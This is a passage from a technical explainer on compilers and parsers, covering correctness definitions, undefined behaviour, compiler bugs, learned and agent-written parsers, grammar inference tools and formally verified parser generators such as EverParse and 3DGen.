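# Machine-made compilers and parsers: how learned systems produce them, how fast they are, and what would justify trusting them

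## What compilers and parsers do, and what "correct" and "fast" mean

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into another language without changing its meaning. The other language is usually machine code, the instructions a processor runs. A parser checks whether an input follows a grammar (the rules for how the pieces of a language fit together) and, if it does, builds a tree or record of its structure. Every compiler contains a parser, but browsers, databases and mail servers also run parsers on whatever data they receive. People have written compilers and parsers since the 1950s, and machine-learning systems can now produce them too. Whether anyone should rely on these machine-made programs depends on what "correct" and "fast" mean for them.

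### One function, from text to machine code

This C function adds two whole numbers and divides the sum by a third:

```c
int share(int a, int b, int n) {
    int sum = a + b;
    return sum / n;
}
```

The LLVM Project's *Life of an instruction in LLVM* (2012) follows a function of the same form through LLVM, an open-source kit for building compilers, and Clang, its front end for C and C++. It uses an old version of LLVM, but the stages have stayed much the same.

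Clang starts with a row of characters and cuts it into tokens, the smallest units that mean something in C (`int`, `share`, the opening bracket and so on), dropping the spaces and line breaks. This function has 26 tokens. The parser then groups them into a syntax tree. The function is at the top, with three parameters and a body below it. The body holds the declaration of `sum`, with a `+` node over `a` and `b`, and the return statement, with a `/` node over `sum` and `n`. Clang's tree also holds things the programmer never typed. The tree for a one-line addition in Visoiu Mistrih's *Life of an instruction in Clang / LLVM* has a type on every expression and a separate node for each read of a variable. *A deep dive into Clang's source file compilation* therefore calls the usual name, "abstract syntax tree", a misnomer.

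From the tree Clang emits an intermediate representation (IR), the form in which a compiler holds a program between source code and machine code. This first version is clumsy on purpose. As *How Clang Compiles a Function* explains, Clang gives each parameter and variable its own slot in memory and goes back to the slot for every use, because noticing that a slot is unnecessary counts as optimisation, and optimisation is somebody else's job. For `share` that recipe yields fifteen instructions, two of which do arithmetic. The optimiser is a series of passes, each of which rewrites the IR. Once they have removed the slots, three instructions remain:

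```
%sum  = add nsw i32 %a, %b
%quot = sdiv i32 %sum, %n
ret i32 %quot
```

Here `i32` means a 32-bit integer and `sdiv` is signed division. The `nsw` flag will matter below.

The last stage fits the code to a particular processor. On x86 chips the integer division instruction computes the quotient and the remainder together, and it takes the number to be divided from two fixed registers (a processor's few built-in storage cells), `eax` and `edx`. The third argument, `n`, happens to arrive in `edx`. So the code generator has to move it out of the way first, and the function ends up as this:

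```
89 d1       mov  ecx, edx          n leaves edx
8d 04 37    lea  eax, [rdi+rsi]    a + b
99          cdq                    widen the sum to 64 bits
f7 f9       idiv ecx               divide by n
c3          ret                    the quotient is in eax
```

The output is nine bytes long. The compiler has replaced the addition with `lea`, an instruction designed for computing memory addresses, because `lea` can add two registers and put the result in a third in one step. The output looks little like the input, so "keeping its meaning" needs a definition.

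### What counts as correct

A parser is correct if it accepts exactly the inputs of its grammar and builds the right tree for each. It can fail by accepting too much or too little, but it can also accept the right inputs and build the wrong trees. C groups `10 - 4 - 3` from the left, which gives 3. A parser that grouped from the right would accept precisely the same texts and give 9, and no test that checked only acceptance would notice. (Where a grammar permits several trees for one input, somebody has to add a rule for choosing between them, or "the right tree" means nothing.)

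The definition of a correct compiler starts from the language's semantics, an exact account of what each program does when run. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, which introduces a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, lists what an outside observer can see of a run: whether and how the program ends, its input and output, and its accesses to variables the programmer has marked "volatile", which may stand for hardware. The list does not include running time or memory use.

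One might then ask that the source program S and the compiled program C have exactly the same observable behaviours. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, rejects this as too strong. C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so S may have several permitted behaviours where C has one. And a compiler may delete a division whose result nobody uses. If the divisor was zero, S would have gone wrong and C does not, which is hardly a complaint against the compiler. Leroy therefore relaxes the condition:

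```
S safe  ⟹  for every behaviour B:  (C ⇓ B  ⟹  S ⇓ B)
```

The notation S ⇓ B means that program S can run with behaviour B, and S is "safe" if no possible run of it goes wrong. So if the source program is safe, every behaviour of the compiled program is one the source could have had, though the compiled program may have fewer. This property is called refinement. If every pass refines its input, so does the whole compiler, which lets people check a long compiler one pass at a time.

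Leroy's definition of a verified compiler sets a condition only on the code the compiler produces, so a compiler that rejects every program meets the definition even though it is useless.

### Undefined behaviour

The condition "S safe" matters a great deal in C, because the language standard gives no meaning to some actions, such as dividing by zero or overflowing a signed integer. These actions are called undefined behaviour, and a compiler may assume that they never happen. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C99 edition of the standard. The list in the current edition, set out in CMU SEI's *CC. Undefined Behavior*, still includes a source file that does not end in a newline.

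The expression `(x + 1) > x`, where `x` is a signed 32-bit integer, is true for every value of `x` except the largest, 2,147,483,647, where adding 1 overflows. Overflow is undefined, so refinement places no requirement on that case, and the compiler can replace the whole expression with the constant 1. Yang and colleagues report that versions of Intel's compiler, GCC and LLVM all did so. The same compilers evaluated the largest integer plus one to the smallest integer, which is also legal, even though it would make the comparison false.

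LLVM represents this licence with the `nsw` flag, short for "no signed wrap". According to *How Clang Compiles a Function*, an LLVM subtraction without the flag wraps around when its result is out of range. The same holds for addition. Clang puts `nsw` on the addition in `share`, so later passes can ignore what would happen on overflow.

A compiler can therefore be correct only with respect to a particular semantics. Unlike the C standard, the version of C that Leroy formalised for CompCert defines signed overflow as wrapping around, so turning `(x + 1) > x` into 1 would be a bug under that definition. Leaving overflow undefined may not make programs much faster. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026) points to results in which optimisations that exploit undefined behaviour brought only small gains in speed.

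### Why miscompilations are hard to trace

A miscompilation occurs when a compiler silently produces a program that does something its source does not allow. Yang and colleagues give a five-line example, a function that stores 1 in one small variable and 255 in another and returns whether the first is greater. It should return 0, but the version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu 8.04.1 compiled it to return 1 at every optimisation level.

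A programmer can't find the bug by reading those five lines, because they are correct. The usual debugging methods don't help much either, since adding a print statement or switching off the optimiser changes the machine code and may change the bug too. The damage also often appears far from its cause.

Cloudflare's *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025) describes a search that took weeks. A network service written in Go had begun to crash occasionally, but only on machines with arm64 processors. The engineers first blamed rare memory corruption, then some old error-handling code. The crashes stopped when they removed that code, but later returned at up to 30 a day. The engineers next suspected a networking library because it used unsafe memory operations, but an audit of the code did not find the cause.

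A memory dump from a crashed process finally revealed the bug. When a function with a large stack frame returns, the program has to adjust the stack pointer, which marks where the current function's data lies. The number to add was too big for one arm64 instruction, so the Go toolchain split the addition into two. If the Go runtime interrupted the program between those two instructions and the garbage collector then walked the stack, the collector read a half-adjusted pointer and the program crashed. Even the minimal test program that Cloudflare wrote to trigger the fault crashed under one Go release and not another, although both releases split the addition.

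Compiler bugs also affect AI services. Anthropic's account, reported by InfoQ (2025), is that a latent bug in XLA, the compiler for its Google TPU chips, affected requests to the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two unrelated faults overlapped with it, and the mixed user complaints didn't point to a single cause.

### Three meanings of "fast"

Refinement does not constrain running time, so a correct compiler may still produce slow code. A "fast" compiler can be one that translates programs quickly or one whose translated programs run quickly. For a parser, "fast" usually means high throughput, measured in bytes processed per second.

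A compiler takes longer to produce faster code. The University of Arizona's *Handout 22*, from a compiler course, calls optimisation probably the most time-consuming pass, so the easiest way to speed up a compiler is to have it produce slower programs. Whether to favour compile time or code speed depends on how often the program will run. An extra minute of compiling that saves a tenth of a second per run takes 600 runs to recover, which makes sense for a video decoder but not for a script somebody is still editing. Throughput is easier to reason about. A parser that handles 100 megabytes a second needs nearly three hours for a terabyte of logs, while one that handles a gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes.

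Claims about code speed also need a baseline. Beating the fifteen-instruction version of `share` is no achievement, because any ordinary optimiser does it.

No compiler can always produce the best possible code, even with unlimited time. Suppose "best" means smallest. The smallest program that prints nothing and runs forever is a one-line loop, so a compiler that always found the smallest equivalent would reduce every silent program that never stops to such a loop. We could then use it to tell whether any silent program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this in general. Every compiler's output can therefore be improved for some programs, which is one reason to try machine learning.

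### Where learning enters, and why the place matters

A model can translate each program itself, for example from C to assembly. It can also work alongside a conventional compiler, choosing which optimisations to apply or writing new ones. Or it can write the compiler or parser, which then runs without it. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies of language models in compilation, divides the field in a similar way, into translators, selectors and generators.

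A model that translates each program itself offers the least basis for trust, because past successes do not guarantee that the next translation will be correct. Suppose it translates 99.9% of functions correctly, with independent errors. A program of 5,000 functions would then have five wrong ones on average, and the chance that all 5,000 are right would be below 1%. Nobody knows beforehand which functions are wrong, so every output needs checking.

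Choosing among existing optimisations is safer than having the model write new ones or rewrite the code directly. Zhang and colleagues say that a valid choice by the model guarantees a valid transformation, but that holds only if the optimisations themselves are free of bugs in every combination. Yang and colleagues warn that developers who use esoteric compiler options can run into bugs quite often, and a model that searches for unusual sequences of passes can run into the same problem. When the model writes a new optimisation or rewrites the code, its output needs a separate check.

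When a model writes a compiler, users need to trust only the compiler, which is an ordinary program. People can read it, test it and perhaps prove something about it, and whatever they establish holds for every later compilation until someone edits the code. The model's own reliability then no longer matters. Because one examination can serve millions of uses, even a very expensive examination may be worth the money.

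Testing every possible input is usually infeasible. A function with one 32-bit argument has 2<sup>32</sup> inputs, about 4.3 billion, which a machine running a billion tests a second can cover in under five seconds. With two 64-bit arguments, there are 2<sup>128</sup> inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and a billion such machines would need about 10<sup>13</sup> years to test them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. A parser has the same number of possible inputs that are 16 bytes long.

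That is only one compiled function, and there is no limit to the number of programs people can write for a compiler to translate. Testers can sample these programs, for instance by generating them randomly, but they learn only about the ones they try. A machine-checked proof avoids checking inputs one by one by reasoning about whole classes of them together, much as two cases were enough to settle `(x + 1) > x` for all 4.3 billion values of `x`.

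## Parsers learned from examples or written by coding agents

The most direct way to learn a parser is to train a neural network on pairs of programs and syntax trees, then have it write out the tree for each new program. In *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples*, Chen, Liu and Song (2017) tried several such networks on two small languages. After training on a million programs averaging 50 tokens, the best network correctly parsed 99.6% of new programs of that length, but none that were 500 tokens long.

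Real programs vary in length, so a parser like that is useless. Chen and colleagues addressed this by giving the network a much smaller task.

### A network that operates a parsing machine

In their design the network controls a small hand-built machine, the LL machine, which takes its name from a classic family of parsing algorithms. The machine keeps a stack of frames. Each frame has a number as its label and holds a short list of trees that are already finished. There are five instructions, and nine steps are enough to parse `x + y`:

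```
SHIFT               move x into the top frame
REDUCE Id, (1)      put an identifier node over x
SHIFT               move + into the frame
CALL 1              open a new frame with label 1
SHIFT               move y into the new frame
REDUCE Id, (1)      put an identifier node over y
RETURN              close the frame, pass its tree to the one below
REDUCE Op+, (1,3)   build a + node over items 1 and 3
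FINAL               output the tree
```

The network picks each instruction using only the label of the top frame, the root of each tree in that frame, and the next token. It has no access to the frames below or to the rest of the program, but the label makes up for this. For example, the remaining text `y * z` is the same after `x +` as after `x *`, but `y` belongs with `z` in the first case and with `x` in the second. The network has to open the new frame with a different label in each case so that it can later tell them apart.

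This restriction made generalisation possible. A frame holds at most three or four trees, so the number of possible situations is finite, however long the program is. Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy language of sums and products. It has ten symbols that can stand at the root of a tree, three labels, and seven possibilities for the next token (counting the end of the input). With up to three trees in a frame, that makes 3 × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) × 7 = 23,331 situations, most of which never arise. A program of 5,000 tokens goes through the same situations as a short one, but more often. A network that has the right instruction for each situation therefore parses programs of any length correctly. The unrestricted networks also had to learn to keep track of a stack, and their training didn't force them to learn a way of doing so that works on programs longer than the training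 examples.

Training was the hard part, because the examples contain programs and trees but not the instructions that lead from one to the other. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each finished tree of

```
reward = −log(α·d + β)
```

where d counts the differences between the network's tree and the correct one. They set α to 3 and β to 0.01. With natural logarithms a perfect tree earns 4.6, a tree with one mistake −1.1 and a tree with two −1.8, so almost all of the reward lies in getting the tree exactly right.

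An instruction sequence can produce the right tree for one example and still be the wrong sequence to train on. In the toy language, nine sequences correctly parse `x + y`, and a network that imitates one of the bad ones can't also parse the other examples. The search therefore has two levels. The first handles each example separately. An outer loop samples a sequence of instruction types, and an inner loop looks for arguments (which label, which node) that make the sequence produce the right tree. This usually leaves three to five candidates per example. The second level picks one candidate for every example and trains a network on the whole selection. If the network gets some examples wrong, the algorithm makes those picks less likely and tries again. Twenty examples with three candidates each allow about 3.5 billion selections, but the algorithm found a workable one within 30 attempts.

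It also needed a curriculum, which started with the shortest programs and began each lesson from the network that the previous lesson produced. Without the curriculum, accuracy on programs longer than those used in training was 0%.

With it, 100 to 150 carefully chosen examples were enough. The network parsed every program in every test set correctly, including 1,000 programs averaging 5,000 tokens, in both an imperative language with 73 grammar rules and a functional one with 66. These languages are small, and handwritten parsers for them take only 89 and 46 lines of Python. The tests also contained only valid programs, so they didn't measure whether the network could reject invalid ones, which a parser must also do. Someone also has to supply the parse trees for the examples, although Chen and colleagues found that writing a parser by hand took them two or three times as long as preparing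 the examples.

### Why valid examples are not enough

Often nobody has any trees, only a pile of inputs that some program once accepted. Recovering a grammar from such samples is called grammar inference, and it has a basic difficulty that a tiny case brings out. Suppose the samples are `n`, `(n)` and `((n))`. Both of these grammars fit:

```
A:   S → n | (n) | ((n))
B:   S → n | (S)
```

Grammar A accepts only the three samples, while B allows any depth of brackets. If B is true, the sample `(((n)))` will eventually appear and rule out A. But if A is true, no valid sample can rule out B, because B accepts everything that A does. Always choosing the smallest grammar that fits doesn't help either, because even if B is true, any finite set of samples also fits a grammar with a fixed maximum depth.

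E. Mark Gold made this into a theorem in 1967. Gold's learner receives valid strings one at a time, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language for good. Let L<sub>k</sub> be the language with at most k nested brackets and L<sub>∞</sub> the language with any number, and suppose a learner succeeds on every L<sub>k</sub>. Feed it strings from L<sub>1</sub> until it answers L<sub>1</sub>, then strings from L<sub>2</sub> until it answers L<sub>2</sub>, and so on forever, making sure that no string is left out. Everything it receives is valid in L<sub>∞</sub>, but it changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails on L<sub>∞</sub>. No learner can therefore identify every language in the collection from valid strings alone. All of them are context-free languages, the class that ordinary programming-language grammars describe, so no learner can do it for that class either. (As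 Johnson (2004) notes, views differ about what exactly the theorem shows, and cognitive scientists have long drawn on it in arguments about how children learn to speak.)

A learner can rule out more grammars if it may ask whether a given string is valid. Asking about `(((n)))` distinguishes A from B, but not B from a grammar that stops at depth four. According to a 1995 result by Angluin and Kharitonov, no algorithm can learn context-free grammars in polynomial time, even with such questions, unless someone finds a fast way to break RSA encryption. Practical tools rely on heuristics that work for the languages people use.

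### Grammars recovered by questioning a parser

GLADE, a well-known tool built by Bastani, Sharma and colleagues, learns a grammar from sample inputs. It looks for repetitions and alternatives, then for recursive rules, and tests its guesses by giving strings to a program that accepts or rejects them. *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (2016) reports that 50 examples were enough for GLADE to learn each of four handwritten grammars almost perfectly.

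"Almost perfectly" here refers to precision and recall. Precision is the share of strings generated from the learned grammar that the real parser accepts. Recall is the share of valid test strings that the learned grammar accepts. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. If B is the true grammar and a tool returns A, precision is perfect, but recall depends on how many of the test strings have more than two pairs of brackets. If most have two pairs or fewer, A will get an excellent score.

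*Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars* (Kulkarni, Lemieux and Sen, 2021) presents Arvada, a later tool that groups parts of sample inputs and tests whether they can be swapped. For the sample `L = n; L = (n+n)`, Arvada begins with a flat tree that has one leaf per character. It groups adjacent characters, such as `(n+n)`, under a new node and checks whether the group is interchangeable with something else in the trees. Replacing each `n` with `(n+n)` gives `L = (n+n); L = ((n+n)+(n+n))`, and the reverse swap gives `L = n; L = n`. The parser accepts both, so Arvada treats the two as alternatives of one rule, `E → n | (E+E)`. This rule allows unlimited nesting, although the sample contained none. If Arvada groups the letters `hile` from the word `while` and swaps them with `L`, the parser rejects `hile = n` and Arvada discards the grouping. It samples at most 50 strings when it checks a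 replacement, so it can still accept a bad merge.

Kulkarni and colleagues also ran GLADE on their 11 test languages, where its recall was only 42% on JSON, 26% on XML and 1% on a toy language with `while` loops. In *Synthesizing Input Grammars*, Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller (2022) report spending about six person-months rebuilding GLADE from its description. Their version produced huge grammars that essentially listed inputs one by one, and its F1 scores were far below the published ones. They had assumed that the mistake was theirs, so Kulkarni and colleagues' results came as a relief. In their abstract, they call the original scores "overly optimistic" and say that some were for the wrong language.

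*Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (Arefin, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) found that the replication was also flawed, because its test sets were full of duplicates. In one set of 1,000 test inputs, 515 were the single character `0`, so a grammar that accepts only `0` would have a recall of 51.5%. Such easy duplicates mostly inflate a grammar's recall, so they don't explain GLADE's poor results in the replication.

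Arefin and colleagues' own tool, XVADA, extends Arvada's method. It tries bracketed text first when looking for groups, and prunes the sample trees to expose simpler constructs, such as an `if` without its `else`. The scores below come from two studies with different samples, so small differences between the tools mean little.

| Language | Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
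| JSON | GLADE | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.59 | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| JSON | Arvada | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| JSON | XVADA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | Arefin and colleagues |
| Tiny-C | GLADE | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.26 | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Tiny-C | Arvada | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.81 | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Tiny-C | XVADA | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Arefin and colleagues |
| Java | XVADA | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Arefin and colleagues |
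| Rust | XVADA | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Arefin and colleagues |
| C | XVADA | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 | Arefin and colleagues |

Tools that learn grammars from examples do fairly well on small languages but poorly on large ones. After 14 hours on C, XVADA produced a grammar that rejected about three quarters of the valid test programs, and about three quarters of the programs generated from it were invalid. Even so, XVADA's average F1 over seven larger languages was 0.47, compared with 0.12 for TreeVada, the best earlier tool.

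Even the good scores may be too high. In *How Good are Input Grammar Miners* (2026), Bettscheider and Zeller argue that the usual tests favour short inputs, and also check whether grammars handle longer combinations of rules. Arvada's precision on Tiny-C was 75% for single grammar elements and 46% for chains of them.

*Context-Free Grammar Inference for Complex Programming Languages in Black Box Settings* (2026), which presents a tool called Crucio, makes a similar complaint about short inputs but draws a different conclusion. Its precision measure takes a valid program, regenerates one part from the learned grammar, and checks the result. Arefin and colleagues object that the unchanged rest of the program hides structural mistakes. On C, Crucio's precision was 0.65 by its own measure and 0.02 when the grammar had to generate whole programs. The complaint about short inputs is fair, but anyone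 who wants to generate test programs from a grammar needs the whole-program figure.

Language models have played a modest part so far. *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.54 on C, 0.53 on Lua and 0.65 on MySQL for NatGI, a similar search guided by a language model. A model that had to write the grammar directly, from one sample program and with no feedback, did worst of the five systems compared. NatGI's scores are much higher than XVADA's, but its tests were probably easier. NatGI's reported gain over TreeVada implies that TreeVada averaged about 0.32 on the large languages, whereas Arefin and colleagues measured the same tool at 0.04 on C, 0.06 on Lua and 0.17 on MySQL. XVADA uses a language model, the small GPT-4o mini, only to give the finished rules readable names. These results therefore don't show how well a current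 coding agent would do if it could also query the parser.

A more basic limit is that all these tools need a working parser to query, so they produce descriptions of existing parsers. Tools that can analyze the parser's code describe it more accurately. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (Bettscheider and Zeller, 2025) reports precision and recall above 99% for seven of nine parsers. But the recovered grammars also reproduce the parsers' mistakes. One grammar recovered from a JSON parser accepts `{true: infinity,}`, which Bettscheider and Zeller note breaks the JSON standard in three places. A grammar can also have perfect precision and recall but build the wrong parse trees, since both metrics measure only which inputs are accepted.

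Grammars learned from examples are used mainly for testing, where wrong parse trees hardly matter. A standard fuzzer using XVADA's grammar for the template language Liquid found five bugs in its Python version, and the developers fixed them.

### Parsers that agents write against a test suite

A coding agent can work from much richer material: a written standard, a suite of inputs with their correct trees, and the source code of earlier parsers. The agents that wrote JustHTML, an HTML parser in Python, had all three. In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Stenström (2025) reports making the design decisions and reviewing the results while the agents wrote the code.

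HTML is hard to parse because browsers have to display even broken pages. The standard prescribes a tree for every input, so a parser can't reject the difficult ones. In `<b>one<i>two</b>three</i>`, for example, the tags overlap, and the parser has to close the italics along with the bold text and then reopen them so that "three" is italic but not bold. Stenström found that handling broken input makes up most of the parsing algorithm.

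JustHTML is an HTML parser with about 3,000 lines of code that took a couple of months to write as a side project. It passes the whole html5lib-tests suite, which has more than 9,200 tests according to the *JustHTML Playground* page. Parsers written in any language can use the suite, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged about JustHTML, calls it the gold standard for checking that HTML parsers agree.

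Once one such parser existed, others followed quickly. Willison had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate JustHTML into JavaScript in four and a half hours, mostly unattended. Anil Madhavapeddy made an OCaml version, and Kyle Howells made one in Swift with Claude. Howells then timed several of them against html5ever, a parser in Rust that predates all of these, and Willison (2025) quotes the results:

| Parser | Total parse time | Relative to html5ever |
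|---|---|---|
| html5ever (Rust) | 303 ms | 1.0 |
| JavaScript port | 1,035 ms | 3.4 |
| Swift port | 1,313 ms | 4.3 |
| JustHTML (Python) | 4,189 ms | 13.8 |

The agent-written parsers are slower, but they are written in Python, which is usually far slower than Rust for this kind of work no matter who writes the code. Measuring how agent authorship itself affects speed would require timing an agent-written Rust parser against html5ever.

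The project doesn't show that agents can write a correct parser from the standard alone, because at one point Stenström had them rewrite JustHTML after a close study of html5ever's code. A parser can also pass every test and still have serious bugs. The Swift port reached 100%, but fuzzing then found inputs that crashed it, as Howells recounts in *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift*. Fuzzing could find these bugs without a correct tree to compare against, because a crash is wrong for any input. Wrong trees would be harder to spot and could do more damage. JustHTML's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now recommends it for cleaning unsafe HTML. If a cleaner and a browser build different trees from the same text, a script that the cleaner treated as harmless text may run in the browser.

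Still, the suite made the project possible. It lets an agent run the parser, look at the failures, change the code and try again thousands of times, without a person judging each tree. It also contains years of other people's decisions about odd cases. But it can't force the code to generalise in the way the LL machine forced Chen and colleagues' network to. An agent writing ordinary Python could pass every test by adding a special case for each failure. JustHTML's size is some reassurance, since 3,000 lines of code leave little room for a special case for each of 9,200 tests.

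Stenström chose HTML because it has a thorough test suite, so JustHTML's success is weak evidence about formats that lack one. For an old in-house format, the only material may be files that the system has already processed. *Generating Inputs for Grammar Mining using Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (2025) points out that a grammar learned from such files lacks edge cases and any features that people have stopped using. If the old parser still runs, an agent can compare its own output with the old parser's on any number of generated inputs, but it will copy the old bugs. If the old parser doesn't run, the agent can write its own tests, but if it has misread the format, the same mistake will probably end up in both the tests and the parser, and every test will pass. Somebody then has to specify the format independently. If they write the specification as a formal grammar, a proof can cover all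 the inputs that no test suite includes.

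## Proving that a parser accepts the right inputs

A proof about a parser needs a grammar and some properties to prove. Take the bracket grammar `S → n | (S)`, which allows any depth of nesting. A parser for it is sound if every tree it returns fits the grammar and spells out the input. It is complete if it returns the right tree for every valid input. It should also stop on every input, valid or not. Each of these silly parsers lacks exactly one of the three properties:

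| Parser | Sound | Complete | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | yes | no | yes |
| Counts the opening brackets before `n` and ignores the rest | no | yes | yes |
| Lists the grammar's strings, shortest first, until one equals the input | yes | yes | no |

The parser that counts brackets turns `((n` into the tree for `((n))`. The tree fits the grammar but represents a different text, so the definition of soundness has to cover the input as well as the grammar.

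A grammar is unambiguous if no input has more than one tree. The rule `E → n | E - E` is ambiguous because it gives the text `n - n - n` two trees, and a parser that returns only one of them can't be complete. Memory safety depends on the code rather than the grammar. A C program might implement a correct algorithm for the bracket grammar but store the open brackets in a 100-byte array, and the 101st bracket would then overwrite other memory.

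### A small checker for an untrusted generator

The simplest safeguard is to check each tree against the grammar as the parser returns it. This ensures that every accepted input is valid (soundness), but it can't show that a rejected input was invalid. Programmers could instead prove the parser correct, but they would have to redo the proof after every change. A parser generator, which turns a grammar into a parser, can produce most parsers for programming languages, so another option is to prove the generator correct. Barthwal and Norrish did this in over 20,000 lines, for a class of grammars too narrow to include C's.

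Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy (2012), in *Validating LR(1) Parsers*, left the generator unproved and checked what it produced. Its output is an LR(1) automaton, a machine with a stack and a table of actions, similar to the LL machine that Chen and colleagues' network operated. The automaton chooses each action from its current state and the next token. For the bracket grammar the table can look like this, where the dot marks how far the parser has got:

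```
state  position   on n      on (      on )      after an S
0      • S        shift 1   shift 2   reject    go to 5
1      n •        reduce by S → n
2      ( • S )    shift 1   shift 2   reject    go to 3
3      ( S • )    reject    reject    shift 4
4      ( S ) •    reduce by S → (S)
5      S •        accept at the end of the input
```

"Shift 2" means to put the token on the stack and enter state 2. "Reduce" means to replace the top of the stack with a finished `S`.

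If a faulty generator leaves out `shift 2` in state 2, the parser still accepts `n` and `(n)` but rejects `((n))` and anything nested more deeply. The checker can find this fault without running the parser, because the generator must also supply a certificate that lists, for every state, the rules the parser may be in the middle of. State 2's list includes `S → ( • S )`, so an `S` must come next. An `S` can begin with a bracket, so the list must also include `S → • ( S )`, which requires the table to have a shift on `(`. The checker rejects the automaton because that shift is missing. If the generator had also left `S → • ( S )` out of the list, the checker would reject the automaton because the list was incomplete.

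These finitely many checks together imply completeness for inputs of any length. The proof takes an arbitrary valid input with its tree and shows that the parser effectively traverses that tree and has the right action available at every step.

Soundness doesn't depend on the table, because before each reduction the program that runs the automaton confirms that the top of the stack matches the rule, and it stops with an internal error if not. A separate check of the table establishes that these errors never happen. If the parser is also complete, the grammar must be unambiguous, because a complete parser would have to return both trees of an ambiguous input, and a deterministic one returns only one tree.

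Jourdan and colleagues knew that their checks didn't guarantee that the parser always terminates. Completeness implies that it stops on valid inputs, but it might loop forever on invalid ones. They therefore gave it a step limit, so at worst it stops without an answer.

The development took about 2,500 lines in the proof assistant Coq. For a C grammar with 263 rules, the generator built an automaton with 505 states, which the checker took 19 seconds to validate. The resulting parser was about five times slower than the unverified parser in CompCert, which made compilation about 20% slower.

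CompCert became slower partly because it now had to parse each program twice. In C, `a * b;` declares a pointer if `a` is the name of a type, and multiplies two numbers otherwise. An unproved parser therefore goes through the program first and labels each name as a type or a variable. The theorem applies only to the labelled tokens, so if a label is wrong, the proved parser can still build the wrong tree for the original program.

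The checker doesn't depend on how the generator built the table, so the generator could also be a neural network or a coding agent. The checker would reject a wrong table, and only that attempt would be wasted. Chen and colleagues' network is already close to this arrangement. It has a finite number of possible inputs, so somebody could record its output for each one and check the resulting table, although the LL machine would need its own checker.

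Learning the grammar is riskier, because the checker only compares a table with the grammar it is given. If that grammar is wrong, like the one XVADA inferred for C, the parser would at best be proved correct for the wrong language.

### Generating the parser from a description

Many parsers read binary data from strangers, and mistakes in them can last a long time. As Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues note in *3DGen* (2024), Linux developers fixed an out-of-bounds access in the kernel's code for TCP headers in 2019, after nearly 20 years. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, generates such parsers from a description in a small language called 3D:

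```
typedef struct _message {
    UINT8 first { first > 42 };
    UINT8 second;
} message;
```

This describes a two-byte message whose first byte is greater than 42. EverParse produces C code and a machine-checked proof that the code accepts exactly the messages that fit the description, stays within its memory, and never overflows an integer. The code also reads each byte at most once, so another program that shares the memory can't change a value between the check and its use.

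For some formats EverParse also generates a serializer, which writes messages out as bytes. The theorems then relate the two directions:

```
parse(serialize(m)) = m
parse(b) = m  ⟹  serialize(m) = b
```

The upper line means that writing a message and reading it back loses nothing. The lower line means that two different byte strings never represent the same message. Digital signatures need this second property because without it an attacker could change the signed bytes without changing the message.

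In *EverParse*, a talk for internet engineers, Ramananandro reports that code from EverParse checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines in Windows and in Microsoft's cloud. The overhead is below 2%. The main effort was writing the descriptions, which took 18 months for about 5,000 lines, according to Fakhoury and colleagues.

Fakhoury and colleagues built 3DGen, which gives that job to the language model GPT-4. One agent reads the internet standard, another writes the 3D description, and a third runs the tools and reports their errors. A constraint solver generates test packets that exercise the different branches of a description, and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, labels each packet valid or invalid. The agents revise the description until it accepts and rejects the same packets as Wireshark, and EverParse then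 turns it into formally verified C code.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried 3DGen on 20 protocols, with five attempts at each, and it produced a description that passed all the tests for nine of them. They traced the 11 failures to disagreements between Wireshark and the written standard, mostly over rules that Wireshark doesn't enforce. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, 3DGen had at least one passing description for every protocol. That result therefore depends on people who read the standards closely and decided whether Wireshark or the standard was right.

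EverParse's developers had already written descriptions for seven of these protocols, which allowed a stricter comparison. Two of 3DGen's descriptions were equivalent to the developers' versions. For three more protocols, the developers had made mistakes and 3DGen's descriptions were right. But 3DGen's descriptions of TCP and IPv4 lacked some necessary conditions. These descriptions had passed every test because no test packet violated the missing conditions. EverParse would have turned them into parsers that were proven to match the descriptions but accepted malformed packets.

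AutoParse, the successor to 3DGen, was still in progress when Ramananandro described it in 2025. It is meant to work on existing software by gathering scattered parsing code into one function, inferring a format description from that function, and substituting a proved parser. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) presents verified tools for CBOR, a compact binary data format, and for CDDL, a language for describing CBOR messages. The tools produce both C and Rust code. When a standard already includes a formal description in CDDL, there is no need for a language model to guess one from prose.

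### lean-zip and its two bugs

Some formats are too complicated for a description language like 3D, so someone has to write the code and the proof separately. This used to take an enormous amount of work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

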